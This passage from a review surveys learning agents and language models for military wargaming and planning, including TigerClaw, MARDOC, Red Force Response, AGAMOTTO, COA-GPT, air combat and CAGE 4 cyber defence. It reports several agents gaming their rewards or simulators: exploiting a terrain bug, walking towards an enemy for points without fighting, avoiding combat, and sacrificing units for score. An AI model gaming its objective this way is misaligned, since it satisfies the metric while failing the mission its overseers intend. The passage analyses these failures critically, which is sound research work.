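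The laboratory also rebuilt TigerClaw in OpSim, a military simulator that connects to the Army's own command software. After 212,000 battles, which took 44 hours on a high-performance computer, the learned Blue commander lost 0.4 units per battle and destroyed 8.4 Red units. A commander that followed doctrinal rules written by experts lost about 4 and destroyed 5.4. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* attributes the difference to a simple tactic. The agent sent only its tanks and infantry fighting vehicles into the fight and kept its vulnerable units away, a plan that a human officer could read, check and use.

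Other learned behaviour was less useful. In early experiments, the agent drove armour across impassable terrain because a flaw in the simulator allowed it. The researchers warn that such tricks often go unnoticed until someone studies the trained policy closely. Park, Vindiola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep reinforcement learning to assist command and control*, count this as a benefit, since hundreds of thousands of battles exposed weaknesses in the wargame that its developers could then repair. This helps people testing a simulator, but it gives staff planning against a deadline more to check.

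All of these agents practised one battle with a fixed starting arrangement of forces. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024) reports that a later map, based on the Army's National Training Center, can randomise the starting forces. A later section discusses robustness, including the paper's tests of how such agents cope with hostile interference.

### Adding doctrine to learning

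*Utility of Doctrine with Multi-agent RL for Military Engagements* (Basak, Zaroukian and colleagues, 2021) tested whether written doctrine could help learning agents, as a single recorded game had. Its approach, called MARDOC, combines doctrine with multi-agent reinforcement learning. Eight friendly marines fought eight enemy marines on a small StarCraft II map with two hills. The doctrine was the envelopment, in which one group holds the enemy's attention from the front while another goes round and attacks from the side or rear. Each marine was a separate learning agent, and the team earned 10 points per kill and 200 for a win. The researchers trained each version for a million steps and repeated the training ten times.

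With MARL alone, all the marines started in one place, and the ten models won 70% of their battles on average. The average rose to 91% when the marines started in two groups, as the envelopment requires, and the rest was left to learning. It reached 92.5% when the approach march was also scripted, so that learning took over only on contact with the enemy. In a version with the split start where the enemy noticed both groups at once, the marines won every battle.

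The scripted envelopment, which followed doctrine without learning, won 100% of the time when the marines could see and shoot across the whole map. When they had the same limits on sight and range as the learning agents, it did worst on every measure, so learning evidently helped under those limits.

Seven of the ten MARL-only models won every battle, and they reached that level earlier in training than the doctrine-guided models. The other three learned to avoid the enemy until time ran out. They won between 0% and 20% of their battles and had the fewest casualties in the study because they hardly fought. Doctrine therefore made training more reliable, but not faster.

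The gap between 70% and 100% is a difference of three failed models. If three failures were distributed at random across two sets of ten models, all three would be in the MARL-only set about one time in ten. The most successful version also faced an enemy with more information, which should have made its task harder. This suggests that either the differences between the doctrine-guided versions are mostly noise or the enemy's behaviour made the extra information useless.

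The enemy's behaviour was certainly a weakness. The built-in program handled alarms in the order they came in and chased whichever group had set off the first one. The best MARL-only model learned to trip the alarm, fall back and rearrange its marines so that the enemy kept pursuing those at the rear while the others shot at it. Most models with a split start learned an ambush in which one group retreated past a hill, luring the enemy towards the other group waiting there. These ambushes worked against an opponent that always gave chase, a strategy Basak and colleagues call highly exploitable. Ambushes are still sound tactics, and they take them as a sign of militarily relevant coordination.

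### Learning agents as the enemy

In the British Red Force Response study, learning agents play Red, the enemy force. Chance, Pender and colleagues built the system at the consultancy Frazer-Nash for a programme of Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory, and describe it in *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*. A Blue commander is meant to enter a plan, and the agents then look for the Red response that would damage it most.

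The air scenario comes closer to multi-domain operations than anything the American team tried. Blue advances on two bridges with eight armoured units, protected by six surface-to-air missile systems, four fighters and a communications jammer. Red has to destroy the armour before it takes the bridges. Red has 12 aircraft (strike aircraft, fighters, aircraft for attacking air defences and one for electronic warfare), four armoured units, an anti-aircraft frigate, a headquarters, and a reconnaissance satellite with its ground station. The fight covers 200 by 100 kilometres and lasts up to an hour, in steps of ten seconds. At each step a unit can move one two-kilometre cell or use its weapon or jammer. Red's units have only the information they get from their own sensors and communications.

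The agents trained with PPO. A unit earned 1 point for destroying a Blue unit, each Red unit still alive at victory earned another point, and a small recurring penalty discouraged waiting. Training and evaluation together took just under 16 hours on a rented cloud machine with one modest graphics card. After 17,587 training episodes, Red won 91% of 200 test campaigns, while a plan written by a human user won 27%.

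In replays, Red's aircraft waited at the edge of Blue's missile range until all the units meant to attack the air defences could strike together, and the strike aircraft followed once the way was open. Red's fighters gathered in the southwest to shoot down the one Blue aircraft whose task was to bomb the satellite ground station. Nobody had told the agents that the station mattered, but they had apparently learned that campaigns go better when the satellite reports keep arriving. A staff could overlook this sort of dependence between domains. Chance and colleagues add that a real Red commander might not accept the risks the agents took.

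The coastal scenario used Command: Modern Operations, a commercial simulator that models weapons and sensors in much more detail. Blue attacks a stretch of coast with 44 tanks and a frigate. Red defends it with a frigate, six F-35C aircraft and four howitzers, and loses the territory within an hour if it does nothing. To win, Red has to learn to save its guided bombs for the tanks.

Here the researchers compared three rewards for the agents. The first, a mission reward, was given for attacks, movement and above all a quick victory. The second rewarded only curiosity. Another network tried to predict what would happen next, and the agents received more reward when it was wrong, which pushed them towards unfamiliar situations. The third combined the two. Agents trained with the combined reward won 85% of 500 test campaigns, beating those trained with the mission reward alone by 18% and those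 trained with curiosity alone by 14%. The curiosity-only agents improved quickly at first but did not hold their gains, probably because nothing in their reward favoured winning once the situation had become familiar.

The coastal simulator's extra detail slowed it to 85 steps a second, compared with 735 for the simpler one. Training on it took 35.5 hours, even though it used only about a quarter as many training steps.

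Blue could not adapt in either scenario. It followed one fixed course of action on the coast, and only Red learned in the air scenario. Chance and colleagues list a learning Blue force as future work. This limitation matters less for a simulated enemy than for a planner, because the wargaming step is meant to show what the enemy could do to a given plan. The 91% is therefore better read as a measure of how vulnerable Blue's plan was in that simulator than of Red's general skill. If the staff moves two missile batteries in response, however, it has a new plan, and testing whether that plan is any better may take the agents another 16 hours.

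### A squad that advanced but did not fight

A small unit planning for that night can't wait 16 hours. AGAMOTTO, a prototype described by Corbett (2026) of the US Army Cyber Institute, is designed around this constraint. It takes a leader's map, routes and known enemy positions from TAK, a widely used military planning application, and rebuilds the situation in a simulator. It is then meant to find a course of action within six hours on one desktop computer with a single graphics card. By comparison, at the Army Research Laboratory's rate of 12,800 battles a day, the 112,000 TigerClaw battles would take almost nine days.

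In the test, one squad of about ten soldiers had to destroy another in a mock village at the National Training Center, using only small arms. A single learner seems to have steered the whole friendly squad. Its only inputs were the squad's position and that of its objective. With the simulator running at 50 times normal speed, the baseline version finished in 3.8 hours. Its reward had levelled off by then, but the squad never destroyed the enemy, and neither side lost a soldier.

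Corbett then changed one setting at a time.

| Version | Average reward | Minutes | Enemy kills per episode | Friendly losses per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.75 | 229 | 0 | 0 |
| No curiosity bonus | 8.20 | 155 | 0 | 0 |
| Slower learning rate | 1.77 | 209 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Shorter horizon | 8.66 | 212 | 0 | 0 |
| No squad rewards | 2.04 | 211 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The versions with the highest rewards killed nobody, and the scoring rule may explain why. Destroying the enemy squad earns 5 points and ends the episode. Each enemy soldier killed earns another 0.45, so wiping out a squad of ten is worth about 9.5 points. Each decision that brings the squad closer to the enemy earns 0.002, and an episode can last 5,000 decisions, so a squad that only approaches can collect up to 10 points. Each decision that moves the squad away loses 0.0008, so a squad that alternated one step forward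 and one step back for all 5,000 decisions would still gain 3 points.

The results are consistent with this calculation. There were no kills in the version without the curiosity bonus, so the squad could earn points from the table only by moving closer. An average of 8.20 points means that it did so in at least 4,100 of its 5,000 decisions.

That shows where the points came from, but it does not prove that the squad avoided fighting *because* approaching earned more reward. The training algorithm maximised a discounted sum, with γ at 0.99, so an endless series of 0.002 rewards is worth only 0.2, and a squad within rifle range should still prefer to win. From 1,000 decisions away, however, the 9.5 points for victory shrink to 0.0004. At that distance, the squad would have had a steady incentive to walk, and the outcome on arrival would have had almost no effect on its choices. The simple explanation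 also does not easily account for the last row of the table, because that version kept the approach reward and still recorded kills.

Corbett gives a different reason. He thinks the training settled too early on paths that were better than their close neighbours, and so missed the much better ones that a leader might find by hand. Both explanations could be true, since a path that collects approach points all the way is a good example of one the training could settle on too early. The near absence of information about the enemy probably hurt the results too. Corbett concludes that reinforcement learning alone is unlikely to be enough for planning on this timescale. He proposes starting the training from the leader's own draft plan, but has not yet tested the idea. In his work, as in the TigerClaw curriculum and MARDOC, the hope was that an agent would find tactics by itself, but the researchers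 ended up turning to a human's plan for help.

Hierarchy might also help. If one order such as "move to that building" replaced 500 small steps, a victory 1,000 steps away would take two decisions and keep 98% of its value. Scotty Black's 2024 work on agents for wargaming uses hierarchical reinforcement learning, and Adonisz Dimitriu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning in Command: Modern Operations that year. Corbett, who cites both, still considers training in complex simulations hard to fit into real-time planning.

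### When the score and the mission come apart

AGAMOTTO is a clear case of reward misspecification, in which an agent scores well but performs its mission badly. The problem is easy to spot there because the squad killed nobody, but it is harder to see when the agent wins.

TigerClaw's scoring rule can reward heavy losses. Blue gains 10 points for each Red unit it destroys and 10 for each of its units that crosses the riverbed, and loses 10 for each unit destroyed. A Blue unit that crosses and is then destroyed therefore scores zero, the same as one that never moved, and it scores 10 if it destroys one Red unit first. Plain reinforcement learning with map images destroyed 15 Red units and lost between 13 and 14 of its own 16, which put it about 15 points ahead on kills and losses, though a commander would hardly call that result a success.

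*On games and simulators* raises the same concern. The learned policies will sacrifice units if that raises the final score, which a human commander may find unacceptable. The researchers already penalised losses but report that the penalty is hard to balance against the other goals. A very large penalty might produce agents like the three MARDOC models that stayed out of the fight altogether, even without a penalty for losses.

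The reward function for the curriculum-trained TigerClaw agent did not penalize fuel use, so the agent was not trained to save fuel. It moved its aircraft three and a half times as far as the human did, and its tanks nearly four times as far. Waytowich and colleagues note that this could use more fuel. In a real operation, the enemy could also attack the supply column that brings the fuel.

Settings that look purely technical can influence tactics. *On games and simulators* describes work by Boron and Darken in which changing the discount factor (γ) alone moved the learned behaviour towards different principles of war, such as massing forces. An engineer who tunes γ to make training run smoothly may therefore be making a tactical choice that belongs to the commander.

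*WARBENCH* (2026), a test of language models in military decisions, warns more broadly that optimising for enemy casualties or ground gained risks repeating the historical mistakes of attrition warfare. A tally of kills and crossings also leaves out the legal and ethical limits on an operation, which need evaluating too.

Better reward rules can remove particular faults. If a unit lost as many points for moving away from the enemy as it gained for moving closer, it would gain nothing by pacing back and forth. In the British coastal scenario, a unit gained half a point for a move, but each step of delay reduced the bonus for victory by a full point, so a unit on its way to winning had no reason to delay. But designers can close only the loopholes they have thought of, and each new mission needs a new rule.

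### Language models as rival planners

A language model can plan without a scoring rule because it takes the mission in words. In *COA-GPT* (2024), Goecks and Waytowich, who had both worked on the TigerClaw agents, gave the same battle to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023. The prompt contained short extracts from doctrine, the mission, the coordinates of the bridges, and the type and position of every unit on both sides. The model returned a plan with a name, a short rationale and one order for each Blue unit, either to attack towards a point or to engage a particular enemy. The simulator then carried out those orders to the end without changes.

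The researchers generated five plans for each version of the system and ran each plan ten times. With text alone, the plans scored higher on average than all the reinforcement learning agents, including the one with the curriculum. Adding an image of the battlefield lowered the score to about the level of the earlier agents. After two rounds of human comments, the best version came within 3.4% of a human expert's average. The model produced a plan in seconds, with no training battles. It also had the flexibility Narayanan and colleagues had hoped to get from reinforcement learning, since it could accept a new map or a different force straight away, while the TigerClaw agents would have needed retraining.

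The 3.4% difference in score between the language model and the human understates how differently their battles went. The language model's plans lost more friendly units than the learning agents did, probably because each unit got one order at the start and could not react afterwards. The human, who gave orders throughout, lost the fewest units and destroyed the most. Under TigerClaw's scoring rule, the language model must have done better than the human on crossings to come so close to the human's score.

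The human comments were also specific. One told the model to send both aircraft units against the enemy's aviation. Another told it to send only the scouts to the northern bridge and to split the rest of the ground force into two groups, one for each enemy artillery unit. Much of the improvement may therefore be due to the person who wrote the comments. Red also stayed in fixed defensive positions while its one aviation unit flew a fixed patrol, which is about the easiest enemy for a plan that can't change.

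Work since then has gone in two directions. One is to measure strategic reasoning directly. *WGSR-Bench* (2025) built a wargame-playing agent around a language model, tried it with a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and judged language models' strategic reasoning to be at an early stage. That verdict is from June 2025, and GPT-4 Turbo is older still, so neither result is much of a guide to what the models of late 2026 can do. They are more useful as examples of how to test strategic reasoning.

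The other direction is to pair a language model with a simulated opponent. *IFPV* (2026) has language models write operational plans under constraints of space, resources and coordination between platforms, then tests the plans in an adversarial simulation that scores them numerically. This division of labour makes sense because language models draft quickly, but a fluent draft can be wrong about ranges, timing or the enemy. Learning agents are slow, but the British study showed that they can be good at finding the flaw in a given plan. The quality of the simulator may matter more than the choice between the two approaches. A later section covers language-model tools already in military service.

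The published record may understate what armed forces have. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), who work in or with South Korea's defence establishment, note in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that public evaluations of complete planning systems are scarce because of secrecy.

### What a win against a script is worth

In *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026) roughly measure how much testing against a scripted enemy overstates a plan's strength. They wrote a program that generates simple plans for 50 artificial scenarios, from maritime interdiction to humanitarian evacuation, and kept Blue's plan fixed in each. Blue won 92% of the time when Red used a single random plan, and 82% when Red drew eight plans and used the best one. A separate measure of Blue's advantage kept falling as Red went from eight plans to 16.

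These numbers come from a toy simulation in which the plans were random samples, a simple attrition formula decided the winner, and no learned policy or language model took part. But Blue's plans were the same in both cases, and its win rate still differed by ten percentage points depending on how thoroughly the enemy had searched for a counter-plan. An enemy with a fixed patrol route does no such search. Vidra and colleagues also found that one of their scenario settings had no effect, because the program stored it as a label and generated the same plans whatever its value. They noticed this when a test of the setting's effect returned exactly zero.

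Fixed scenarios also make a policy look better than it is, because an agent that fights the same battle 112,000 times can learn to win that battle without learning skills that apply to others. *On games and simulators* cites a study by Walsh and colleagues, who compared ten games with ten real command and control processes and found them very different, mostly because games have fixed, well-defined rules that agents regularly exploit.

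A simulated win shows that this opponent can be beaten in this simulator from these starting positions. That is often enough to be useful to a staff testing its own plan. If learning agents playing Red find a way through Blue's air defences, officers can watch the replay and judge whether a real enemy could do the same, and a false alarm takes up only an afternoon. The same win is less useful for a planning aid, because the real enemy will not follow the script the plan was built to beat. It is even less useful for a controller that has to act in battles nobody has rehearsed.

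A failure to win is harder to interpret. If the agents playing Red train overnight and never beat Blue's plan, the plan may be sound, or Red may not have learned to fight. The three MARDOC models learned to do nothing, and Corbett's squad walked towards an enemy it never fought, even though its reward levelled off as if training had succeeded. Any plan would look safe against such opponents. Before relying on the result, a staff would need to see the same agents beat a plan known to be bad.

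## Experiments within single domains, and the problem of joining them

Researchers who study one domain usually model it in more detail than the brigade-scale simulations did, down to a fighter's rudder or the malware on a server. This detail makes their results more informative about that domain, but it also makes the domains harder to join, because each simulator has its own clock, types of action and scoring scale.

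### Air combat between small teams

In 2020 a learned agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a series of simulated one-on-one fights run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Team combat also requires deciding which aircraft should attack and which should evade. Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using teams of three, mixing F-16s with the older, slower A-4 Skyhawk. The work involved the research arm of armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency. JSBSim, an open-source flight model, calculates the aircraft's motion in steps of 0.01 seconds.

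The agents work on two levels. Each aircraft type has three low-level policies: one for attacking, one for manoeuvring into position behind an enemy, and one for fleeing. These policies set the roll, pitch, rudder and throttle and decide when to fire, and they observe only their own aircraft and the nearest enemy. A "commander" policy chooses which of the three each aircraft uses, based on that aircraft, its two nearest opponents and its nearest friend. All F-16s share one commander network and all A-4s share another, but the network runs separately for each aircraft, so no central commander observes the whole fight. A choice lasts for at most 15 low-level steps. If each of those is one step of the flight model, the commander policy chooses again at least every 0.15 seconds, a timescale closer to that of a pilot's reflexes than to that of a human commander's orders.

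The researchers first trained the low-level policies in one-against-one fights. The opponents initially flew towards random points, then chased the agent. Later opponents were copies of the agent, and the final ones used a mixture of learned behaviours. The researchers then froze these policies and trained the commander in three-against-three fights. Its opponents had no learned commander and instead had fixed odds of attacking (40%), manoeuvring for position (40%) or evading (20%).

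The training algorithm adapts a recent alternative to PPO to several agents. It maximises

ρ·Adv − (|Adv| / 2ε)·(ρ − 1)²

where ρ and Adv mean the same as in PPO. PPO's clip only removes the incentive to raise an action's probability beyond a set limit, while the squared term here actively pulls the probability back.

The commander gets between 1 and 5 points for a kill, with the most for a shot from directly behind, and loses 5 when an aircraft crashes or is shot down. Losing one aircraft to destroy one enemy therefore scores zero at best. The attack policy's scoring rule is harder to balance. It gives 1 to 10 points for a kill and up to 0.05 points per step for holding a good position. At 100 steps a second, two seconds of perfect pursuit score as much as the best possible kill. Whether endless pursuit would score higher than a kill depends on the discount factor, γ. Endless pursuit scores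 5 points with γ at 0.99, but 50 with γ at 0.999. This calculation shows how a short time step can inflate a small reward, but it doesn't show how the trained aircraft behaved.

Selmonaj and colleagues report that the two-level design improved both learning efficiency and combat performance. The simulation models flight more realistically than weapons. It has no missiles, and an enemy inside a narrow cone 3.5 kilometres long has an 80% chance of being destroyed at each step, or 96% over two steps. A real aircraft cannon is rarely effective beyond about a kilometre. The results are better evidence that hierarchy makes a hard control problem learnable than that these tactics would win a real fight. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by the same group (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025), presents the approach as a planning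 aid, a way to find effective courses of action cheaply in simulation. A later section covers flights in which such policies act as controllers of real aircraft.

### Cyber defence in CAGE Challenge 4

The best-documented test of teams of learning agents in cyber defence is *CAGE Challenge 4*, from The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues write in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* that they designed the environment specifically to test MARL on an enterprise network. In its scenario, a country called Florin patrols its border with drones, and its neighbour Guilder attacks the computers at the drones' base station.

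An episode lasts 500 steps and works as follows:

1. The simulator draws a new network, with one to six servers and three to ten user machines in each security zone. Four defending agents guard one zone each, and a fifth guards the three zones of the headquarters. Nobody guards the contractor's network that controls the drones, and the attacker starts there.
2. Every step brings new alerts, some of them false alarms caused by ordinary users. The simulator reports each alert once, so a defender without memory forgets it.
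3. A defender that is free chooses an action. Blocking or allowing traffic takes one step, examining a machine or setting up a decoy takes two, removing malicious software takes three, and restoring a machine to a clean state takes five.
4. Attackers, at most one per zone, look for services to exploit. A fast scan takes one step and has a 75% chance of raising an alert, while a quiet one takes three steps and has a 25% chance. Breaking in takes four more steps, gaining full control takes two, and disrupting the service takes another two.
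5. Simulated users try to work. The defenders share a penalty whenever a user can't work or an attacker disrupts a service.

The fastest attack on a known machine therefore takes nine steps. Even a defender that detects the break-in as soon as it succeeds, at the end of step five, and immediately starts restoring the machine finishes at step ten, one step too late. A good defender has to act on earlier, less reliable signs, and so risks restoring a healthy machine, which stops its user from working.

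The team normally loses 1 point each time users in one of the two operational zones fail to do their local work, but it loses 10 while that zone's drone mission is active. These penalties are the mission's main effect on the score. No drone flies in the simulation, so a successful attack lowers the score but doesn't interrupt a patrol's video.

Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*, compared several ways of training the five defenders. Each zone defender has 92 possible actions and the headquarters defender has 242, so a single central defender would face about 17 billion joint actions at each step. Landolt, Würsch and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cybersecurity*, give this scaling problem as a main reason to use several agents. The hierarchical version also splits each defender's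 decision between a master policy, which chooses whether to investigate or recover, and a learned sub-policy, which then chooses the machine and the tool.

In the most successful version, the master was a hand-written rule to recover if there were clear signs of a break-in and otherwise investigate. In another version, the master was trained while the sub-policies stayed fixed, and in a third, the master and sub-policies were trained together. The "flat" versions had one policy per defender and no master. All versions used PPO. Scores are averages over 100 episodes, and the best possible score is zero.

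| Defenders | Usual attacker | Attacker focused on disruption | Recoveries aimed at infected machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written master, learned sub-policies | −129.5 | −173.2 | 73% |
| Flat, a separate critic for each agent | −179.8 | −247.2 | 27% |
| Learned master, fixed sub-policies | −181.6 | −278.8 | 61% |
| Master and sub-policies learned together | −237.6 | −350.2 | 37% |
| Flat, one central critic | −245.7 | −333.0 | – |

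Hierarchy with the hand-written rule had losses 28% lower than the better flat version, but hierarchy with a learned master did no better than flat learning. Singh and colleagues report that the learned master trained three to five times faster, though this comparison favours it because its sub-policies had already trained under the hand-written rule. The learned master also wasted far fewer recoveries on clean machines, a difference the score alone does not show. The central critic came last against the usual attacker, even though it had access to the true state of the whole network during training. This result fits Amato's warnings about such critics.

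Improving what the defenders observed mattered at least as much as the architecture. In tests with the flat version, remembering old alerts raised the reward by 12%, adding evidence of malicious files by another 42%, and adding visits to decoys by a further 11%.

Hand-written defenders did better still, taking the top four places in the 2024 competition. The best of the other entries, described in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025), finished fifth. Its five agents represent the network as a graph of machines and their connections, and apply the same learned calculation to every machine, so the policy can handle a network of a new size without retraining. King and colleagues report that, according to the organisers, other MARL entries did badly mainly because they could not adapt to the randomly generated networks.

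*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) reports that the competition's winner scored −113.8 and the graph-based defender scored −193.7. Doing nothing scores about −6,593, so both avoided at least 97% of that loss. Singh's hybrid came after the competition and would have finished third. Reported scores for more recent learning systems range from about −150 to −132, but Rice and colleagues examined five published comparisons and found that none gave all the information a reader would need to compare the scores.

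Some differences in score also have less to do with defence than they appear to. The simulator deducts one point for each order to restore a machine, a penalty that the official tables leave out. In Rice and colleagues' reruns, the hybrid beat the graph-based defender by 50.9 points, and 40.3 of those came from ordering fewer restores. Restoring less often could still be a sign of better judgement, but an organisation with cheap backups would value it differently. Scores also depend on luck in training. When Rice and colleagues repaired faults in the graph-based defender's training code and retrained it from three random starting points, the final averages ranged from −190 to −317. That spread is more than twice the gap between the hybrid and the flat defenders, so comparing one training run of each design would give only weak evidence of which is better.

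CAGE 4 is also a weak test of teamwork. Singh and colleagues found that attackers rarely reach directly from one zone into another, so each defender can mostly look after its own machines. The rules let some defenders exchange 8-bit messages, enough to name a zone and a machine, but these helped only slightly, even against an attacker modified to scan other zones half the time. The graph-based agents trained independently. Good results on CAGE 4 show that learned policies can divide up the work of defending a network, but they are little evidence of how such policies would handle jobs in which one agent's action is useless without another's.

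### Sea and space

The ship and the satellite in the strait example would pose a different kind of problem for learning agents. A fighter can correct a bad turn within seconds, but a frigate that sails 100 nautical miles in the wrong direction at 20 knots needs five hours to sail back. Macro-actions, such as sailing to a destination, patrolling an area or switching on the radar, therefore suit the frigate. Deciding when to use the radar is harder, because switching it on reveals the ship's position as well as the enemy's.

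Singh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Alec Wilson and colleagues that applied MARL to the cyber security of maritime operational technology, the computers that control machinery on board ships. Such work involves both a ship and a network, but protecting the network is a different task from deciding where the ship should go.

A satellite can't change its orbit on short notice. At an altitude of 500 kilometres it circles the Earth in about 95 minutes and can photograph only some of the places it passes over. The agent has to decide which target to photograph, when to save power and when to send the images down. It gets no reward for an image until a ground station receives it, perhaps an orbit later, so the training algorithm has to connect the reward with a much earlier choice. Several satellites also need to avoid photographing the same target while ignoring another. If they can exchange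 messages only through ground stations, each may have to choose a target before it knows what the others found, which makes the task a Dec-POMDP.

### Joining the clocks

The air and cyber rows in the table describe the experiments above. The sea and space rows are sketches of how a designer might set up the frigate and the satellite, not published experiments.

| Domain | Time step | Observations | Actions | Reward |
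|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air: three against three | 0.01 seconds | Own aircraft, nearest enemies and friend | Steering and firing; choice of three tactics | Kills and position, minus losses and shots; separate for each agent |
| Cyber: CAGE 4 | An abstract step; actions last one to five | Alerts and firewall settings, mostly for the agent's own zones | Choice of a tool and a machine | Penalties for failed work and attacks; shared |
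| Sea: frigate | Minutes to hours | Own sensors and reports from others | Destination, sensor settings, weapons | Safe and timely arrival |
| Space: imaging satellite | Seconds during a pass, then a long wait | Power, stored images, coming passes | Target to photograph, time to transmit | Useful images delivered |

The simplest way to join these is to run everything on the fastest clock. At 0.01 seconds per step, the ship's two-day passage takes 17.3 million steps, and the ship has nothing to decide in nearly all of them. The cyber simulator is also hard to fit because its steps have no fixed length in seconds. If restoring a real machine takes half an hour, one step is six minutes and a full episode covers 50 hours, about as long as the ship's passage. But then changing a firewall rule also takes six minutes, or 36,000 steps in the fighter's simulator.

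Event-based decisions avoid most of the waste. Each agent chooses again only when its last action ends or something important happens, such as the loss of the cyber access. If an action lasts k steps, its value is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s′)

where V(s′) is the expected value of the situation in which the agent makes its next choice. The discount has to follow elapsed time. Suppose instead that it applied once per decision, with γ at 0.99. Reopening the strait two days from now would keep 99% of its value for a ship that makes one decision on the way, and practically none for a cyber agent that decides every second. Two members of the same team would then disagree about how much the mission is worth. Discounting by elapsed time removes the disagreement, but γ has to be about 0.999996 per second for the reward to keep even half its value over two days.

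A joined system also needs a rule for when each agent's action ends. In Selmonaj and colleagues' air combat model, all the aircraft choose again as soon as one of them finishes or abandons its tactic. That is reasonable when every tactic lasts a fraction of a second. If the frigate and the cyber agent shared this rule, the ship would have to reconsider its destination after every firewall change. The agents could keep separate schedules, but the training algorithm would then have to compare decisions that start and end at different times.

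In CAGE 4, actions that take different lengths of time cause serious problems even within one domain. The simulator discards any order sent to an agent that is still busy, without reporting an error, and still deducts the point if the order was to restore a machine. Rice and colleagues added a simple supervisor that ordered restores on infected machines and tested it against a harsher attacker. Only 60.5% of its orders to the graph-based team took effect, and 35.8% of those to the hybrid team. Waiting until each agent was free improved the scores by 173 and 316 points per episode. The hybrid team had seemed to respond less well to supervision in the first results, mostly because its agents were busy more often. A headquarters could easily make the same mistake by sending orders to ships, pilots and software that are still busy.

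Long actions also complicate training. The graph-based defender's training code skips the steps during which an agent is busy and adds the rewards from those steps to the agent's *next* decision. A restore's results can therefore count towards the action that follows it. Rice and colleagues trained four pairs of defenders, one in each pair with skipping and one without. In every pair, the defender trained with skipping was behind after 100 updates and ahead after 200. After 400 updates, the defenders trained with skipping averaged −458 and the others −708. Skipping clearly changed what the agents learned, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of moving the rewards from skipping's other effects.

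### Joining the rewards and the simulators

A mission that spans several domains needs a common scale for valuing outcomes. In the air experiment, the commander's score for a three-against-three fight can range from −15, if the team loses every aircraft and destroys nothing, to +15, if it destroys every enemy from behind without a loss. In CAGE 4, the difference between the flat defenders and the hybrid was 50 points. If a designer added the two scores together, that improvement in cyber defence would outweigh the 30-point difference between total defeat and total victory in the air. Rescaling the scores would still require somebody to decide how many hours of lost email are equivalent to losing one F-16.

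The alternative is to reward only the mission's result, such as whether the strait is open by a deadline. That removes the exchange rates but gives the agents very little to learn from. It also requires a simulator that can model how events in one domain affect the others. CAGE 4 would have to replace its mission penalties with a chain of physical effects, in which an attack on a server interrupts a drone's video, the staff loses track of a missile battery, and the strike then misses it. Physical attacks would also change the network, since a missile that hits a headquarters destroys some of its computers and leaves the cyber defenders with fewer to protect. Graph-based agents could run on the smaller network because their policy doesn't depend on a fixed number of machines, but they would still need training on what to protect next.

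Each link in such a chain needs an estimate of how likely it is and how long the effect lasts. Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021), at the research organisation MITRE and the US National Security Agency, propose a partial solution for cyber. Agents train in a fast simulation, and researchers use a slower emulated network, with real hosts, to estimate the simulation's probabilities and check the learned policies. They also argue that network defence has no single set of fixed rules, because threats, networks and goals all change. A joined simulator would have the same difficulty in every domain. It would also need data on effects between domains, such as how long a cyber attack blinds a particular radar, which armed forces have good reasons to keep secret.

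Existing standards can connect simulators, but training also needs the connected simulators to run much faster than real time. Selmonaj and colleagues trained their pilot agents in a specialised flight simulator, then linked them to VR-Forces, a widely used defence simulator, through a protocol that keeps both synchronised in real time. This works well for a demonstration, but at that speed 10,000 one-hour battles run one after another would take more than a year. Every connected simulator has to be fast, because the slowest one limits the speed of the rest.

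Red Force Response trained agents across air, land, sea and space with a shared clock and reward. However, its battles were too short to require decisions such as sending a ship out of port two days early, and its electronic attacks consisted of jamming rather than network intrusions that take months to prepare. A shared clock and reward can therefore work if the designers choose a mission in which the domains already operate at similar speeds.

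For longer missions, the cyber results suggest training specialists first and a coordinator afterwards, since training both levels together did worse than either two-stage approach. But specialists trained alone would not have learned to avoid interfering with one another. The hand-written coordinator also lost its advantage when Singh and colleagues gave it a third option, blocking traffic between zones, which stops attackers but also stops the defenders' own users from working. They could not find a clear rule for when to block traffic, so the coordinator did it at random a quarter of the time when there were no signs of a break-in. Its results became unstable, and the learned coordinator did better. When they removed the penalty for blocking users, the hand-written coordinator worked well again. Commanders in multi-domain operations often face similar trade-offs. Jamming a coastal radar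 may also disrupt friendly communications, and holding aircraft back for a satellite pass may expose the ship.

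## Tests with degraded information, changed scenarios and hostile interference

Most of the agents described so far fought under the conditions they had trained in, with working sensors and communications. Armed forces expect to lose some of their sensors and communications in a war against a capable enemy, so some researchers have tested agents under conditions that differ from their training. They have reduced how far the agents can see, switched off satellite navigation, moved the starting positions, fed the agents false data and trained opponents specifically to beat them. An agent can do well in one of these tests and badly in another, so it helps to separate the causes of poor performance first.

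### Chance and intent

| What differs from training | Example in the strait | Usual cause |
|---|---|---|
| Limited view and sensor error | Fog hides a launcher, or radar places it a mile off | Weather, equipment, concealment |
| Lost or delayed messages | A report on a ship moving at 20 knots arrives half an hour late, when the ship may be 10 nautical miles away | Faults, terrain, jamming |
| Denied satellite navigation | A drone can measure the range to a launcher but can't place it on the map | Mostly jamming |
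| Lost or replaced teammates | The enemy shoots down the jamming aircraft, and a different type takes over | Enemy fire, breakdowns |
| Changed terrain, laydown or mission | The batteries have moved to the other shore, or the task is now an evacuation | Choices by either side |
| Deception and corrupted data | The enemy sets up a decoy launcher or plants a false radar track | Intent |
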